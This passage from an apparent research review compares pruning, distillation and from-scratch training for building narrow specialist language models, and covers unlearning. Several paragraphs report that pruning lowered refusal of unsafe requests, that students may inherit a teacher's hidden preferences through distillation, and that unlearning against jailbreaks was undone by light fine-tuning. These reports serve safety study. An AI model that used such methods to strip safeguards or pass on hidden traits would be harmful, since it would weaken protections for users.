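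The researchers compared how many neurons and training examples each small network needed to reach 97% accuracy. Both kinds of pruning beat distillation and training from scratch. Pruned networks could also be smaller, since the other methods couldn't consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

For language models, the narrow task was predicting the next token in Python documents from GitHub:

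| Method | Starting weights | Sizes tried |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, then retraining | Llama-3.2-1B | 50% to 95% of neurons removed, along with 50% to 90% of the residual stream's dimensions |
| Distillation from Llama-3.1-8B | Random | From 4 layers of width 256 to 32 layers of width 2,048 |
| Training from scratch | Random | The same |

Among models of the same size given the same amount of Python text, the pruned models predicted Python much better than the others. In a separate test, a model pruned more lightly, with half its neurons and a fifth of its residual dimensions removed, matched the original model's loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps of retraining. That is about 350 million tokens if the batch size was the same as for the models trained from scratch.

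But the distilled models started from random weights, while the pruned ones started from weights that Meta had already trained on a huge amount of text, and the comparison doesn't count that training. Llama 3.2 was itself made by pruning and distillation, so distillation had contributed to the weights of the better-performing models. A specialist like VulnLLM-R also starts from a pretrained model, so it doesn't have the disadvantage that the distilled students had here.

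It is also unclear whether the pruned models were narrow, because the researchers tested them only on Python. They may not have been, since after enough retraining, models pruned at random did about as well as models pruned of the parts that seemed least important for Python (with light pruning, the random version's loss was 1.301). The original model therefore doesn't seem to have a separate set of Python neurons, or at least not one that this method can find.

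The group lasso, which had removed the unwanted skill from the parity networks, was less useful on the language model. It made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python, and plain pruning followed by retraining was more efficient. The researchers left the group lasso out of the comparison with distillation, so pruning won without the method that had made the parity networks narrow.

They see a deeper question behind these results, which is how a general model gets its ability. If the ability comes from many circuits for particular tasks, a developer should be able to transfer only the ones a specialist needs. If it comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow model may never be as strong as a general one.

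### How much an existing model helps

Later work confirms that starting from trained weights saves a lot of training, though the advantage shrinks with more data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, pruned an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 200 billion tokens. They removed about half of it, retrained the rest on 50 billion tokens, and compared it with new models of the same design. The table gives average accuracy on eight general tests:

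| What they removed | New model, 50 billion tokens | Pruned model | New model, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron method) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Channels and attention heads (FLAP method) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (Wanda method) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

With the same amount of training after the starting point, the pruned model always did better. In the last column, the new model was trained on as many tokens as the original and pruned models used in total, and the results are mixed. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch catches up with pruning when pruning removes large parts, but the FLAP row is an exception. Even with equal tokens, pruning took roughly 60% more computation in total because the original model was larger, but a developer who downloads a finished model only has to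 do the retraining.

Pruning's advantage almost disappeared when the researchers removed 81% of the model. Michaud and colleagues removed up to 95% of the neurons and still saw a large advantage, perhaps because they trained on far less text. A very small specialist with plenty of training data may therefore gain little from its parent's weights.

Xu and colleagues didn't test distillation. *KDFP* (2026), a study of distillation methods, offers some evidence against pruning. Students made by removing layers from the teacher did so badly on the study's limited training budgets that its main results omit them. Separately pretrained smaller models were much better starting points. But *XPERT* (2026) reports that a 570-million-parameter model built from parts of a larger one did better on one dataset after training on 2 billion tokens than a model trained from scratch did after 10 billion. How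 well inherited weights work evidently depends on how the developer selects them.

Developers can combine pruning and distillation. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models that Mistral made by pruning a larger model in stages and distilling after each stage. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes the same combination for a Polish model. It cites earlier results in which combining the two methods needed less than 3% of the original pretraining data and gave MMLU scores up to 16% better than those of same-size models trained from scratch.

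Pruning can also change a model's dispositions. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing layers from small chat models cut their refusal rates on unsafe requests from 66–97% to 29–51%. The retraining data then determined how much of the refusal returned. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned version on a mixture that included safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. When the retraining data had no safety examples, the pruned model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

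Distilling a pruned model from its parent also carries a possible risk that the student will inherit the parent's preferences. A student trained on number lists generated by its teacher picks up the teacher's preferences most easily when both start from the same weights. A pruned student keeps some of its parent's weights, but it is not known whether the two remain similar enough for this to happen.

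### Specialists trained from scratch

A model trained only on its subject has no earlier knowledge left in its weights, and it needn't have a teacher. Elsner, McNally and colleagues (2026), in *V-REX*, describe one that writes reports on veterinary X-rays. They trained it on 15 million pairs of images and text belonging to Mars Petcare. (A language model had corrected typos in the reports, so even this training text wasn't entirely free of another model's influence.)

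The researchers used F1 to compare the findings in each report with those in a veterinarian's report. After five days of training on one processor, their model with 504 million parameters scored 0.38. PaliGemma, a general model with about 3 billion parameters, also scored 0.38 after five days of full fine-tuning on the same data, but only 0.13 with LoRA. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.20 without fine-tuning.

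This shows that a specialist trained from scratch can match a fine-tuned general model, though the comparison favoured V-REX. Its image encoder had already been trained on the same veterinary data, and the five days don't seem to include that training. o3 also did the grading, and PaliGemma is not a particularly strong general model by current standards.

Elsner and colleagues attribute part of their success to a vocabulary made for X-ray reports. With it, an average report takes 31 tokens, compared with 106 for a recent OpenAI vocabulary. A model that gets 2% of tokens wrong completes 10 tokens without a mistake 82% of the time, but 20 tokens only 67% of the time. The comparison assumes that long tokens are as easy to predict as short ones, which seems doubtful. A better explanation may be that the reports are short and mostly follow the same structure, unlike software, which is far more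 varied.

The result closest to software security is much less encouraging. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch on bug reports, forum posts and other text that developers write about code, then compared each with an existing model of the same design. The new models scored an average of 9.4 points lower on software-related tests, while further training of the existing models raised their scores by 1.5 points.

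Two models that scored about 40 points lower account for most of the 9.4-point average gap. Without them, the gap is about 3.5 points. All the models also trained at a maximum learning rate one fiftieth of the one Michaud and colleagues used, which may have been too low for models starting from random weights. When trained on more text, the four smallest new models came within 0.2 points of the existing ones on average.

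Even a model trained only on software text may not be very narrow. Peña and Herbold fine-tuned every model on general language tests before scoring it, much as in a relearning test. The new models scored an average of 9.8 points lower than the existing ones, but one was only 0.8 points behind. Bug reports contain a lot of ordinary English, which a model can learn.

Medical researchers have had the same debate for years. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) lists well-known biomedical models of both kinds. In French, further training a general model gave competitive results at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. Some newer work omits the comparison. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model trained only on engineering calculations for shafts, and acknowledges that a general model fine-tuned on the same data might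 do as well.

A developer can also mix the specialist data into broad pretraining from the start. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that when specialist text made up 1% to 5% of pretraining, models did better in the subject after fine-tuning than models that saw the text only during fine-tuning. On mathematical proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 3-billion-parameter model that saw the proofs only during fine-tuning. On chemistry, which was more like the general web text, the method closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes. Models pretrained on specialist text also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, so the method produces specialists that are better but less narrow.

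### Forgetting everything but one subject

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, tried to make a general model narrow without listing what it should forget. As in the unlearning method MaxEnt, they trained it to give every token equal probability, but on varied text that it had generated itself. At the same time, they fine-tuned it on medical instructions. With λ setting the balance, the loss was

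$$L = \lambda L_{\text{forget}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{retain}}$$

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%, while its GSM8K score fell from 71.3% to 0.4%. Jailbreaks (prompts written to evade a model's safety training) had produced harmful answers more than a quarter of the time, but almost never did afterwards. Some other abilities partly survived, especially in subjects close to medicine, such as biology.

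The researchers also trained models from random weights on the medical instructions alone. These models didn't learn to write basic sentences and scored almost zero. The medical dataset had only about 52,000 examples, compared with 15 million for V-REX, so the models probably failed because they had too little data. The result is weak evidence that a medical model can't be trained from random weights.

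The forgetting was also easy to undo. After fine-tuning on 400 general instructions, one of the models gave harmful answers in about 40% of attempts. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that their method suppresses abilities without fully erasing them. They recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards, which in practice rules out releasing the weights.
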